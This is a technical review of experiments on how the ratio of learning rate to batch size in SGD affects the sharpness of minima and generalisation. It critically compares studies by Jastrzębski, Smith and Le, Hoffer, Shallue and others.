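Jastrzębski and colleagues tested three expectations on small image networks: that runs with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size have matching learning curves, that higher ratios lead to wider minima, and that wider minima do better on new data. Several other groups have since run related experiments.

### Runs with equal ratios

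The simplest test multiplies η and B by the same factor. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.001 and B = 128, and again with both five times as large. The accuracy curves nearly coincided when plotted by epoch, although the second run made a fifth as many updates. The curves were also similar when the ratio rose and fell during training, whether the learning rate cycled between 0.001 and 0.005 or the batch size cycled between 640 and 128. Runs with equal ratios also matched under ordinary decay schedules, which cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 60, 100, 140 and 180 for ResNet-56 and halved it every 25 epochs for VGG-11.

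*Three factors influencing minima in SGD* compares the minima of two trained networks by interpolation. It computes the loss at points (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ on the straight line between their final weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The faster the loss rises near one end, the narrower that minimum is along that line. The two minima looked equally wide for VGG-11 networks trained with learning rate η = 0.1β and batch size B = 50β, which keep the ratio η/B at 0.002 for any β.

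Learning rate decay allows a harder test, because cutting the learning rate both shortens the steps and lowers the noise, and it is not obvious which of these helps. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, separated the two by keeping η constant and multiplying B by five wherever the usual schedule would divide η by five. They trained a 16-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with this schedule, the usual one, and a hybrid that increased B at the first change and cut η at the later ones. Plotted against epochs, the three curves were almost identical in both training loss and test accuracy, whereas they should have differed if the learning rate itself had to fall. Test accuracy was also almost identical across the schedules with plain SGD, Adam and two forms of momentum.

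Smith and colleagues then also raised the starting values. With momentum, the noise depends on η/(B(1 − m)), where m is the fraction of the previous update that carries over. All four schedules below start with the same value of this ratio and run for the same number of epochs. Accuracies are medians over five runs.

| Schedule | Starting η | Starting B | m | Updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
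| Decaying learning rate | 0.1 | 128 | 0.9 | about 80,000 | 94.3% |
| Growing batch | 0.1 | 128 | 0.9 | about 29,000 | 94.2% |
| Growing batch, higher η | 0.5 | 640 | 0.9 | under 6,500 | 94.2% |
| Growing batch, higher η and m | 0.5 | 3,200 | 0.98 | under 2,500 | 93.5% |

The third schedule made less than a twelfth as many updates as the first, and its accuracy was a tenth of a point lower. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that large batches do worse simply because they make fewer updates. The comparison also avoids the batch normalisation problem that Shallue and colleagues found in Keskar's experiment, because Smith and colleagues computed the normalisation statistics over groups of 128 images at every batch size. However, the largest batches, of 5,120 images, were used only after training was under way, and Keskar's warm-start runs had already suggested that large batches do little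 harm at that stage.

Momentum is a plausible cause of the drop in the last row. It takes about B/(N(1 − m)) epochs to build up, and old gradients take about as long to decay. For the first schedule this is 0.03 epochs at the start of training, and for the last it is 3.2 epochs, so the last schedule's updates are too small early on and respond slowly when the loss surface changes.

There are other limits to how far η and B can be scaled together. Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied both η = 0.1 and B = 50 by the same factor β, using increasingly large values of β and five random seeds for each. Accuracy on held-out validation images followed the same curve up to a certain β, then departed from it at larger values. At some settings, training diverged for at least one seed. The accuracy curves differed more with a smaller training set than with 45,000 images.

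The theory predicts a breakdown at large β, since η sets how coarsely SGD simulates the SDE. Jastrzębski and colleagues also attribute the breakdown to a failure of the central limit theorem, which they expect with large batches and small datasets. That explanation is doubtful, because averages over more examples are closer to Gaussian. A better candidate is the theory's use of 1/B in place of the exact noise factor. At B = 1,000, this approximation overstates the noise variance by about 2% if N = 45,000 and by 11% if N = 10,000. The central limit theorem is a concern when batches are small, and the abstract of the 2017 version lists batches that are too small among the causes of breakdown.

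### Higher ratios, curvature and accuracy

The main evidence on the width of minima comes from a grid of runs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, so the ratio η/B varied by a factor of 800. They trained for 300 epochs and kept only the networks that reached about 100% accuracy on the training set. The trace of the Hessian required too much computation, so they measured its largest eigenvalue and its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. As η/B rose, both measures of curvature fell and validation accuracy improved. The 2017 version reports similar results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and for a 20-layer network with good and bad starting weights.

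Keeping only networks that fit the training data rules out the objection that the low-ratio runs had simply failed to learn. But every run had the same number of epochs, so the runs with the highest ratio covered 800 times as much SDE time as those with the lowest, and curvature can keep falling after a network has classified every training example correctly. In the one-weight coin model, for example, raising the predicted probability of the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the curvature tenfold and leaves training accuracy at 100%. Some of the flatness at high ratios may therefore come from longer effective training, and the grid cannot separate this from the effect of noise.

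Interpolation between ResNet-56 networks gave results consistent with the grid. The baseline had η = 0.1 and B = 128. One comparison network had B = 1,024, which lowers the ratio eightfold, and the other had η = 0.01, which lowers it tenfold. The loss rose more steeply near both low-ratio networks than near the baseline. Lowering the learning rate and increasing the batch size therefore had similar effects, which the theory predicts but an explanation based on batch size alone would not. However, each plot shows the loss along a single line through a space of many thousands of dimensions, and Jastrzębski and colleagues offer the plots only as qualitative illustrations.

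A third experiment compared four schedules for training VGG-11 on CIFAR-10: a constant learning rate, a learning rate that jumped between two levels, a learning rate that moved in a triangular wave, and a batch size that jumped between two levels. Cyclic learning rates, which rise and fall repeatedly, often give better test accuracy than constant ones. In each cyclic schedule, the highest level was five times the lowest. Jastrzębski and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the cycle length for each schedule by grid search and measured curvature at the point of best validation accuracy.

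| Schedule | Largest eigenvalue | Frobenius norm per weight | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 19.46 | 1.50 | 0.056 | 88.17% |
| Learning rate, two levels | 10.96 | 0.42 | 0.054 | 90.23% |
| Batch size, two levels | 9.04 | 0.52 | 0.057 | 90.24% |
| Learning rate, triangular | 9.79 | 0.37 | 0.067 | 89.94% |

All three cyclic schedules ended in minima about half as sharp as the constant schedule's, measured by the largest eigenvalue, and were about two points more accurate. Cycling the batch size worked as well as cycling the learning rate, so the benefit probably comes from the changing noise rather than the learning rate itself. Jastrzębski and colleagues add that cyclic schedules end at a higher loss, which would fit their reaching wider but shallower minima. Their results support this only for the triangular schedule. The other two losses are within 0.002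 of the constant schedule's, and one is lower.

Among the cyclic schedules, curvature does not predict accuracy. The triangular schedule had the lowest Frobenius norm and the lowest accuracy of the three. The flattest minimum also differs between the two measures of curvature.

In the last experiment, Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with random ones. They trained a fully connected network with 256 hidden units for 1,000 epochs, over the same range of learning rates and batch sizes as in the Fashion-MNIST grid, and compared the networks that had memorised the random labels with at least 99.9% accuracy. Among these, networks trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size classified new digits more accurately, whether the higher ratio came from a smaller batch or a larger learning rate, and with or without momentum. The correlation between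 the ratio and the norm of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, was −0.58. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, the ratio accounts for about a third of the variation in curvature.

All these experiments vary the training settings and measure both curvature and accuracy. They can show that the ratio affects each of them, at least for a fixed number of epochs, but not that lower curvature causes better accuracy, because the ratio could affect the two separately. Testing that claim would require changing the curvature while holding the ratio fixed, or changing the ratio while holding the curvature fixed.

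### Why there might be a best noise level

Noise cannot help without limit, since a run with enough of it never settles. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, predicted that test accuracy should peak at an intermediate noise level. Their argument uses the Bayesian evidence for a model, which is the probability it gives to the training labels when averaged over all the weights considered plausible beforehand. Near a minimum,

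−ln(evidence) ≈ total training loss + ½ Σ ln(λᵢ/τ).

The λᵢ are the curvatures of the total loss, summed over examples, and τ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, which encodes prior beliefs about the weights. The evidence increases with a minimum's depth through the first term and with its width through the second. If one of two minima is a hundred times sharper along one direction, its total loss must be lower by ½ ln 100, or about 2.3, for the evidence to be equal. This is 3.3 bits, the same as the sharper minimum's extra description length in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument. Rescaling the weights changes the curvature but not the exact evidence, provided that the penalty is rescaled to match.

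The evidence can be computed for small linear models, where it worked well. Smith and Le trained a logistic regression on 800 MNIST images to tell zeros from ones. With correct labels, the evidence was highest at the penalty strength that gave the lowest test loss. With random labels, the evidence was always higher for guessing than for the trained model, even when the model fitted every training label.

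The link to SGD comes from the Gibbs distribution for isotropic noise, which is proportional to exp(−2BL/(ησ²)), where L is the average loss. Bayesian inference gives the weights a probability proportional to exp(−NL), leaving aside the penalty, and so chooses between minima according to their evidence. The two distributions agree when

B = ησ²N/2.

The best batch size should therefore grow in proportion to both the learning rate and the number of training examples. Smith and Le express this as a best value of the noise scale ηN/B, which is proportional to η/B for a fixed training set. They concede that real gradient noise is not isotropic, so the derivation suggests this scaling but does not prove it.

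They tested the scaling on a network with 800 hidden units and 1,000 MNIST images, few enough to compare small batches with the whole training set. With a learning rate η of 1, training failed for batches below about 10. Above that, test accuracy after 10,000 updates rose to a peak and then fell as the batch grew. When they varied the learning rate, the best batch size was proportional to η over two orders of magnitude. The peak accuracy did not fall until η reached about 3, where they think the discrete steps stopped following the SDE. The best batch size was also proportional to the training set size N above about 20,000 images, and the gap between small and large batches shrank as N grew. The results also fitted well with a further rule that the best batch size grows as 1/(1 − m), where m is the momentum.

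This design is stronger than the Fashion-MNIST grid in one respect. Smith and Le gave each run 10,000/η updates, so every run covered the same amount of SDE time and only the noise varied. Large batches still did worse, and fewer updates cannot be the reason. The experiment is tiny, though, and they did not measure curvature in it. It is also a poor test of the Bayesian evidence, because the network had no penalty on large weights (τ = 0) and the formula then gives no finite answer. When Smith and Le added a penalty, most of the accuracy gap disappeared, so in this network ordinary regularisation gave much of the benefit that had come from gradient noise.

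Smith and Le also checked whether the noise is Gaussian, which every version of the theory assumes. For one randomly chosen weight at the start of training, the distribution of single-example gradients had two peaks, while the distribution of averages over 30 examples had one peak and a slight skew. This suggests that the Gaussian assumption is reasonable at common batch sizes, though the check covered only one weight in one network.

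### Larger grids

He, Liu and Tao (2019), in *Control Batch Size and Learning Rate to Generalize Well*, ran the largest of these correlational studies. They trained 1,600 networks, using ResNet-110 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20 batch sizes from 16 to 320 and 20 learning rates from 0.01 to 0.20. They trained each network for 200 epochs without momentum or learning rate decay, and the final training error was close to zero. They then measured the relationship between B/η and test accuracy using Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises. The correlation was −0.97 and −0.98 for ResNet-110 on the two datasets, and −0.98 and −0.94 for VGG-19.

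These correlations are strong, but a rank correlation does not measure how much accuracy changes with the ratio. The batch sizes also stop at 320, far below the 5,000 that Keskar used. Runs with B = 16 made twenty times as many updates as runs with B = 320, so the effect of noise is again hard to separate from the effect of the number of updates. He et al. also scored each network by its best test accuracy over all 200 epochs. With a constant learning rate, a noisy run fluctuates more from epoch to epoch, so taking the maximum tends to inflate the scores of runs with high ratios.

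The pattern also reversed for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 with B = 16, where the correlation between learning rate and test accuracy was −0.80, so raising the ratio tended to lower accuracy. At B = 32 there was almost no correlation, and from B = 64 upwards it was strongly positive. We would expect this if most of the grid lay on one side of Smith and Le's peak.

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) found the peak more directly. Across several network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy stayed roughly constant when batch size and learning rate rose together, and fell when either was too large relative to the other. Neither setting had much effect by itself, and after accounting for learning rate, the paper found no consistent large-batch gap up to batches of 8,192. Results on Tiny ImageNet did not follow the same pattern.

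Neither of these grids includes a measure of curvature. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) measures it in runs where η and B change together at a fixed ratio, a kind of test that the Fashion-MNIST grid lacks. Test accuracy stayed about the same, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue was lower in the runs with larger learning rates. This conflicts with the VGG-11 interpolation plots, in which equal ratios gave equally wide minima. Sharpness can therefore change while accuracy does not, so the association between them in other grids may exist only because both depend on the ratio.

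### A test with a different measure of sharpness

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) repeated the comparison in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, using a sharpness measure meant to be unaffected by rescaling the weights. The measure is Tr(G⁻¹H), where G is the Fisher matrix, and rescaling changes G and H in ways that cancel. However, they could estimate only the diagonal entries of the two matrices, and they added a small constant to each entry of G to avoid dividing by nearly zero, so the cancellation is only approximate.

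In the batch-size runs, Fisher sharpness was always about 430 to 500 times the ordinary trace of the Hessian. One would expect a nearly constant multiple if the added constant were much larger than most of the entries of G. The results are therefore best read as results about the ordinary trace.

Ahmed and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. The table orders their two sets of runs by the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Values for η = 0.01 are averages over three seeds, and the others come from one seed each.

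| η | B | η/B (× 10⁻⁵) | Fisher sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 0.78 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 512 | 1.95 | 802,797 | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 7.8 | 386,247 | 80.3% |
| 0.01 | 32 | 31 | 128,412 | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 128 | 39 | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 128 | 78 | 95,287 | 60.9% |

Sharpness falls almost steadily as η/B rises, whether the change comes from η or B. Accuracy rises to a peak and then drops, and the flattest network in the table is the least accurate. In the single-seed comparison of learning rates, accuracy fell from 80.7% at η = 0.01 to 60.9% at η = 0.1, while sharpness fell by three quarters.

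Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to a failure to converge, and say that sharpness predicts accuracy only once a run has reached a real minimum. This is plausible for η = 0.1. They make a similar argument for the run with B = 32, which was flatter than the run with B = 128 but three points less accurate. However, they do not report the training losses that would confirm it, and without an independent test of convergence, almost any exception could be dismissed as a failure to converge. A single curve of accuracy against the ratio, with a peak near 8 × 10⁻⁵, explains the results more simply and is consistent with Smith and Le's prediction.

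Ahmed and colleagues also claim that sharpness should be proportional to B/η. Sharpness did rise between B = 32 and B = 512, but by a factor of 6 on CIFAR-10 and 185 on MNIST, rather than the predicted 16. The proportionality also does not follow from their theory. They assume that every minimum has zero loss, and the odds between two minima of equal loss do not depend on η/B. They describe their bound on the gap between training and test loss as showing that flatter minima generalise better, but the printed bound becomes looser as sharpness falls.

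The MNIST runs are also relevant to the concern about training length. With η = 0.01 and B = 32, sharpness fell from 15,232 after 5 epochs to 190 after 20, while test accuracy rose only from 97.9% to 98.5%. Five epochs at B = 32 contain as many updates as 20 epochs at B = 128, and the B = 128 run with the same seed finished with a sharpness of 7,629. The larger batch therefore gave a flatter solution after the same number of updates. The comparison is rough because the learning rate had decayed in only one of the runs, but it suggests that much of the flatness of small-batch solutions on MNIST came from making more updates.

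The same explanation does not work for CIFAR-10, where sharpness at B = 128 rose during training, from 308,825 after 5 epochs to 386,314 after 30. Extra updates would therefore not have brought it down to the 128,412 of the B = 32 runs. Accuracy in the same B = 128 run rose along with sharpness, from 69.9% to 80.7%.

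## The view that large batches fail from too few steps and poor tuning

Most comparisons of batch sizes give every run the same number of epochs. Under this epoch budget, a run with B = 4,096 makes one update for every 32 made by a run with B = 128. A step budget gives both runs the same number of updates, but the large-batch run then processes 32 times as many examples.

Hoffer et al. and Shallue et al. attribute the large-batch gap to unequal numbers of training steps and poor tuning. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) agree that many reported gaps have these causes, but they found one that remained after they matched the number of steps and tuned the learning rate.

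### Distance from the starting point

Hoffer and colleagues measured how far the weights moved from their initial values during the first phase of training, when the learning rate was high. At every batch size, the distance grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. At that rate, the weights need a million steps to move twice as far as they did in the first thousand. A random walk on a flat surface would typically need only about four thousand.

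They explain the slow growth with a model from statistical physics, a random walk on a random landscape. In this model, the loss at two points a distance d apart typically differs by an amount proportional to d^(α/2), where α describes the shape of the landscape. To travel a distance d, the weights must cross barriers of about that height. The number of steps t needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so

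t ~ exp(d^(α/2)), and therefore d ~ (log t)^(2/α).

The measured distance d grows in proportion to log t, which corresponds to α = 2. Hoffer and colleagues assume that wide minima generalise better and that the weights must travel at least a distance d to reach a minimum of width d. This takes about exp(d) steps, so a large-batch run limited to a fixed number of epochs stops too early.

The evidence for the landscape model is thin. Hoffer and colleagues moved the initial weights of ResNet-44 by random distances in a thousand random directions. The spread of the resulting changes in loss grew in proportion to distance, as α = 2 requires, but any smooth loss behaves this way over short enough moves. They also mention a simpler explanation for the logarithmic growth. Gradient descent produces it without any noise when a classifier can separate its classes perfectly. In the one-weight model of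 a coin that always lands heads, the slope of the loss at large w is about −e^−w, so dw/dt ≈ e^−w and w grows as log t.

The number of steps also cannot explain all of the difference in distance. Going from 1,000 steps to 20,000 multiplies log t by only 1.4, whereas Keskar's small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the start as the large-batch ones (though Keskar used Adam, and Hoffer's group used SGD with momentum). Hoffer and colleagues did find that travel was fastest at B = 128 and slower for larger batches.

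### Three remedies for the gap

The claim that extra steps help does not depend on the landscape model, and Hoffer and colleagues tested it directly. They trained six networks with momentum and published training schedules, using a large batch of 4,096 and a small batch of 128 (256 for the wide ResNet). They then made three changes to the large-batch runs.

The first change is the square-root rule, which multiplies the learning rate by about 5.7 for ResNet-44. The second, ghost batch normalisation, stops the normalisation from depending on the batch size. It divides a batch of 4,096 into 32 groups of 128 and normalises each group with its own statistics, while the gradient averages over all 4,096 examples. At test time, the network uses running averages of the statistics from training.

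The third change, regime adaptation, stretches the schedule so that the large-batch run makes as many updates as the small-batch run. For ResNet-44 this takes 32 times as many epochs. The table gives validation accuracy as Hoffer and colleagues added the changes one at a time.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | + higher η | + ghost normalisation | + equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
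| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

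On ResNet-44, the large batch lowers accuracy by 6.73 points. The higher learning rate recovers 3.20 of them, ghost batch normalisation another 1.20, and training for as many steps as the small-batch run another 2.57, which puts the large-batch network 0.24 points ahead of the small-batch one. Hoffer and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the small number of updates. But the first two changes closed nearly two thirds of ResNet-44's gap without any extra updates, and across the six networks this share ranged from 45% on MNIST to 90% for VGG. The shares depend on the order of the changes, and extra steps might have recovered more if they had come first.

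The higher learning rate probably helped by restoring noise. As an alternative to raising it, Hoffer and colleagues multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with a mean of one and a variance that grows with the batch size. This returns the noise in each step to its small-batch level without changing the average step, and it worked about as well as the higher learning rate. Dropout (switching off random parts of the network) and random label changes, which add noise with a different covariance, did not narrow the gap. These results support the view that gradient noise itself is useful.

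The last column is harder to reconcile with the ratio theory, which implies that extra epochs cannot fully make up for a low ratio. The large-batch ResNet-44 had a ratio η/B about 5.7 times lower than the small-batch network and still performed slightly better. However, it also processed 32 times as many examples as the small-batch network, which kept its original schedule and might also have improved with longer training.

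Keskar's runs ended at a plateau in the loss, but Hoffer and colleagues found that a plateau doesn't reliably show that a run has had enough steps. When they kept training at the high initial learning rate after the validation error had flattened, they saw no change at first, but the final network was substantially better once they lowered the learning rate.

In *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022) doubt that longer training or learning rate scaling closes the gap. They cite experiments, including Keskar's, in which it persisted, and attribute it to the signals inside the network. For a layer of m units and a batch of n examples, these signals form an m × n matrix. If the entries were random, the matrix's smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which it stretches any vector, would be about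 √m − √n. With 1,024 units, that is about 24 for a batch of 64 and 2 for a batch of 900. They argue that small singular values make training erratic.

But the calculation mostly reflects the shape of the matrix, and the value would also shrink for a larger batch passed through a well-trained network. Oyedotun and colleagues hold every setting except batch size fixed when they define the problem, so their account does not cover what happens when the learning rate changes with the batch.

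### Tuning every batch size separately

In their main experiment, Shallue and colleagues set a goal for the validation error, rather than a fixed budget, and counted the steps that each batch size needed to reach it. They did this for 35 workloads, each a combination of dataset, network and training algorithm. The datasets held between 45,000 and about 26 billion examples of images or text, and the algorithms were plain SGD and two forms of momentum. In total they trained 168,160 networks.

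For each workload and batch size, they ran a new search for the best learning rate, momentum and, where it applied, decay schedule. A search usually included 100 trials that did not diverge. If the best trial lay near the edge of the search range, or no trial reached the goal, they changed the range and searched again. For each batch size, they recorded the fewest steps any trial needed to reach the goal.

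In every workload, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps needed to reach the goal, which Shallue and colleagues call perfect scaling. The savings then shrank, and eventually larger batches did not reduce the steps further. Perfect scaling ended at batch sizes between 16 and 8,192, depending on the workload, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to 65,536. They never saw a larger batch increase the number of steps needed.

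This pattern explains why epoch budgets make large batches look bad. A batch k times as large gets 1/k of the steps, so it can match the smaller batch only while scaling is perfect. Shallue and colleagues reran part of a study by Masters and Luschi, in which an eight-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 did worse with batches above 16. Perfect scaling did end at 16 with plain SGD, but Nesterov momentum extended it to 256, so the apparent limit on batch size was partly due to the optimiser.

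Shallue and colleagues also compared the final errors of different batch sizes. Large batches did better under step budgets, while small batches did better under epoch budgets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained until the error had almost stopped improving, which took millions of steps for small batches and thousands of epochs for large ones. The remaining differences were small enough to be random variation.

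*Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that the effect of batch size also depended on the training budget when fine-tuning language models with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Large batches did worse when the number of examples was fixed, but when every run made 200 updates, larger batches generally did better, with diminishing returns. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD falls further behind Adam in language modelling as the batch grows, but can catch up with enough steps.

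In one of their experiments, Shallue and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Batches above 16,384 could not reach the goal of 25% error within the training budget until the researchers added label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones. Strengthening the penalty on large weights and adding Gaussian noise to the gradients had not worked.

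Shallue and colleagues acknowledge that small-batch noise may act as a form of regularisation (anything that reduces overfitting), and that label smoothing can take its place. Google likewise advises practitioners that performance should not depend on batch size if the optimiser settings are well tuned, the regularisation is sufficient and well tuned, and the run has enough steps. This is sensible advice, but as a scientific claim it is hard to refute, because anyone can attribute a remaining gap to insufficient regularisation. A large batch that needs label smoothing to match a small one has also lost a benefit that the small batch provided on its own.

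### A recent report with a fixed learning rate

Tyagi and Wang (2026), in *Tula*, report much larger drops in test accuracy from large batches. Accuracy for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fell from 82% at B = 128 to 37% at B = 2,048. For MobileNetV3, a small network for mobile devices, it fell from 80% at B = 256 to 20% at B = 8,192.

Their setup lists a single initial learning rate for each network, 0.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.01 for the others, and mentions no retuning for different batch sizes. The learning rate also falls after a set number of epochs, so the large-batch networks had made few updates when it first fell tenfold. AlexNet trained on about 9,000 images and its first cut came after 25 epochs, by which point it had made about 1,760 updates at B = 128 but only 110 at B = 2,048. MobileNetV3 had made about 4,700 updates before its first cut at B = 256 and fewer than 150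 at B = 8,192.

Tyagi and Wang's other experiments show how much the learning rate matters. At B = 1,024, they multiplied the gradients by 2, 4, 8 or 16, except at steps where the gradient's size was changing quickly. In SGD, this has nearly the same effect as raising the learning rate. ResNet-50 improved with every factor, while AlexNet improved only with a factor of 2.

Increasing the learning rate in proportion to batch size was less reliable. Tyagi and Wang tried this, starting from B = 128, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. At B = 1,024, the scaling raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.67% to 83.33% but lowered VGG-11's from 83.30% to 7.50%. LARS, an optimiser that rescales the update for each layer, raised ResNet-50's accuracy at B = 4,096 from 64.72% to 86.77%.

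Such a gain may not require a specialised optimiser. Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, found that Nesterov momentum and Adam can match or beat LARS and the related LAMB at large batch sizes. Tyagi and Wang present their losses as examples of the generalisation gap, but with so few updates and no retuning, their results are weak evidence on whether large batches are harmful in themselves.

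### When noise or curvature limits the learning rate

Smith, Elsen and De explain why raising the learning rate can make up for a larger batch only up to a point. Curvature sets one limit on the learning rate. As in the one-weight bowl, a noiseless step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If η exceeds 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the weights overshoot by more at every step and training diverges. The other limit comes from noise, whose strength depends on η/B.

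With small batches, noise limits the learning rate more tightly than curvature does. The best learning rate is well below the curvature limit of 2/λ_max and keeps η/B near its best value, so it doubles when the batch size doubles. In this noise-dominated regime, runs with different batch sizes perform about equally well after the same number of epochs. With large batches, the learning rate reaches the curvature limit before η/B reaches its best value. In this curvature-dominated regime, the best learning rate no longer rises with batch size.

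For example, suppose the best ratio of learning rate to batch size is 0.001 and curvature limits the learning rate to 0.5. The best learning rate is then 0.1 at B = 100 and reaches the limit at B = 500. At B = 2,000 the learning rate still cannot exceed 0.5, so the ratio is at most 0.00025, a quarter of its best value.

Smith, Elsen and De tested this on a 16-layer wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. With plain SGD, the best learning rate rose in proportion to batch size up to about 512 and then stayed constant. Test accuracy was flat up to the same point and then fell. Momentum made no difference below 512 but helped above it, because it damps oscillation in steep directions, which permits a higher effective learning rate, η/(1 − m). This also explains why momentum extended perfect scaling in Shallue's experiments.

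The same pattern appeared for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. As the batch grew from 256 to 4,096, test accuracy fell from 77.0% to 76.1% with plain SGD but only to 76.8% with momentum. Under an epoch budget, the training loss also gets worse at large batch sizes, so these experiments do not show that noise improves generalisation.

### A gap at equal steps

To separate generalisation from training speed, Smith, Elsen and De trained the same wide ResNet for 9,765 updates at every batch size. (Their introduction gives 9,725, but 200 epochs at B = 1,024 come to 9,765.) They searched a grid of learning rates for each batch size, ran each setting 15 times and averaged the best 12 runs. They used ghost batch normalisation over groups of 64 images, so normalisation did not vary with batch size. Momentum was 0.9, so the effective learning rate was ten times η.

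| B | Epochs | Best effective η | Effective η/B (× 10⁻³) | Test accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 4 | 15.6 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 512 | 100 | 4 | 7.8 | 94.2% | 0.171 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 8 | 7.8 | 94.5% | 0.107 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 8 | 3.9 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 16 | 3.9 | 94.7% | 0.025 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 4 | 0.5 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 32 | 2.0 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
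| 32,768 | 6,400 | 32 | 1.0 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

Accuracy rises up to B = 2,048, as Shallue's results would suggest, because a larger batch uses more data in the same number of steps. It changes little from there to 8,192 and then drops sharply. The runs with the two largest batches made as many updates as the run with B = 2,048 and reached a lower training loss, so they had fitted the training data well enough.

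The runs with the largest batches also made thousands of passes through the same images, which could have caused overfitting. Smith, Elsen and De found that B = 16,384 did no better with fewer steps. Separately, at B = 64, accuracy levelled off after about 800 epochs but did not fall, even after 6,400. Overfitting from too many passes therefore probably doesn't explain why the largest batches did worse on this network.

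A step budget avoids giving large batches too few updates, but it can give them too many passes through the data. This is a more plausible explanation for the results of some of the other networks. Without batch normalisation, the wide ResNet's accuracy peaked at 94.6% at B = 128 and fell to 93.0% at B = 2,048. Under the step budget, these batch sizes trained for 400 and 6,400 epochs, and at B = 64 this network's accuracy declined when training went beyond 400 epochs. A small language model had the same problem. Its test perplexity, a measure of error on new text, rose from 81.7 at B = 64 to 92.2 at B = 256. The larger batch trained for 160 epochs, but at B = 64 perplexity had already begun to rise after 56.

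The main table also does not fit a simple version of the ratio theory. The best η/B at B = 8,192 was a quarter of that at B = 16,384, yet accuracy was two points higher at the smaller batch size. The SDE behind the theory assumes a learning rate well below the curvature limit, so it may not apply to these batch sizes. The experiment supports the claim that small-batch noise helps, but does not support using η/B alone to measure how much.

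### The best learning rate for long training

If noise only slowed training down, longer runs should work best with lower learning rates. Smith, Elsen and De tested this by fixing the batch size at 64 and increasing the budget from 50 epochs to 6,400. For each budget, they found the learning rates that gave the lowest training loss and the highest test accuracy. The best rate for training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the best rate for test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. Without batch normalisation, the best rate for test accuracy did not fall.

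Their schedule linked the final learning rate to the initial one, so they repeated the experiment and tuned the two separately. The best initial rate for test accuracy was constant for budgets above 400 epochs, while the best final rate fell quickly as the budget grew. The benefit seems to come from a high learning rate early in training. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its best rate for test error fell with longer budgets, because at higher rates it overfitted before the first learning rate cut.

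Smith, Elsen and De interpret the main result as evidence for a best noise level early in training. However, the batch size was fixed, so the learning rate and the ratio η/B changed together. A high learning rate also lowers the curvature limit 2/η, which could help even without noise by preventing SGD from settling in sharp minima.

### Reconciling the two large studies

The results of Shallue and colleagues and of Smith, Elsen and De are compatible, partly because both groups had difficulty at very large batch sizes. On the wide ResNet, accuracy at B = 4,096, the size of Hoffer's large batches, was only 0.2 points below its peak. It fell sharply above 8,192, and Shallue's group needed label smoothing at similarly large sizes on ImageNet.

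The studies also measured different things. Shallue's main experiment measures how quickly a run reaches a goal, so it cannot detect differences beyond that goal. If the goal for the wide ResNet had been 92% accuracy, B = 2,048 and B = 16,384 would both have reached it, even though their final accuracies differed by 2.4 points. Shallue's group chose goals that runs could reach reliably in a practical time, which makes such differences easy to miss.

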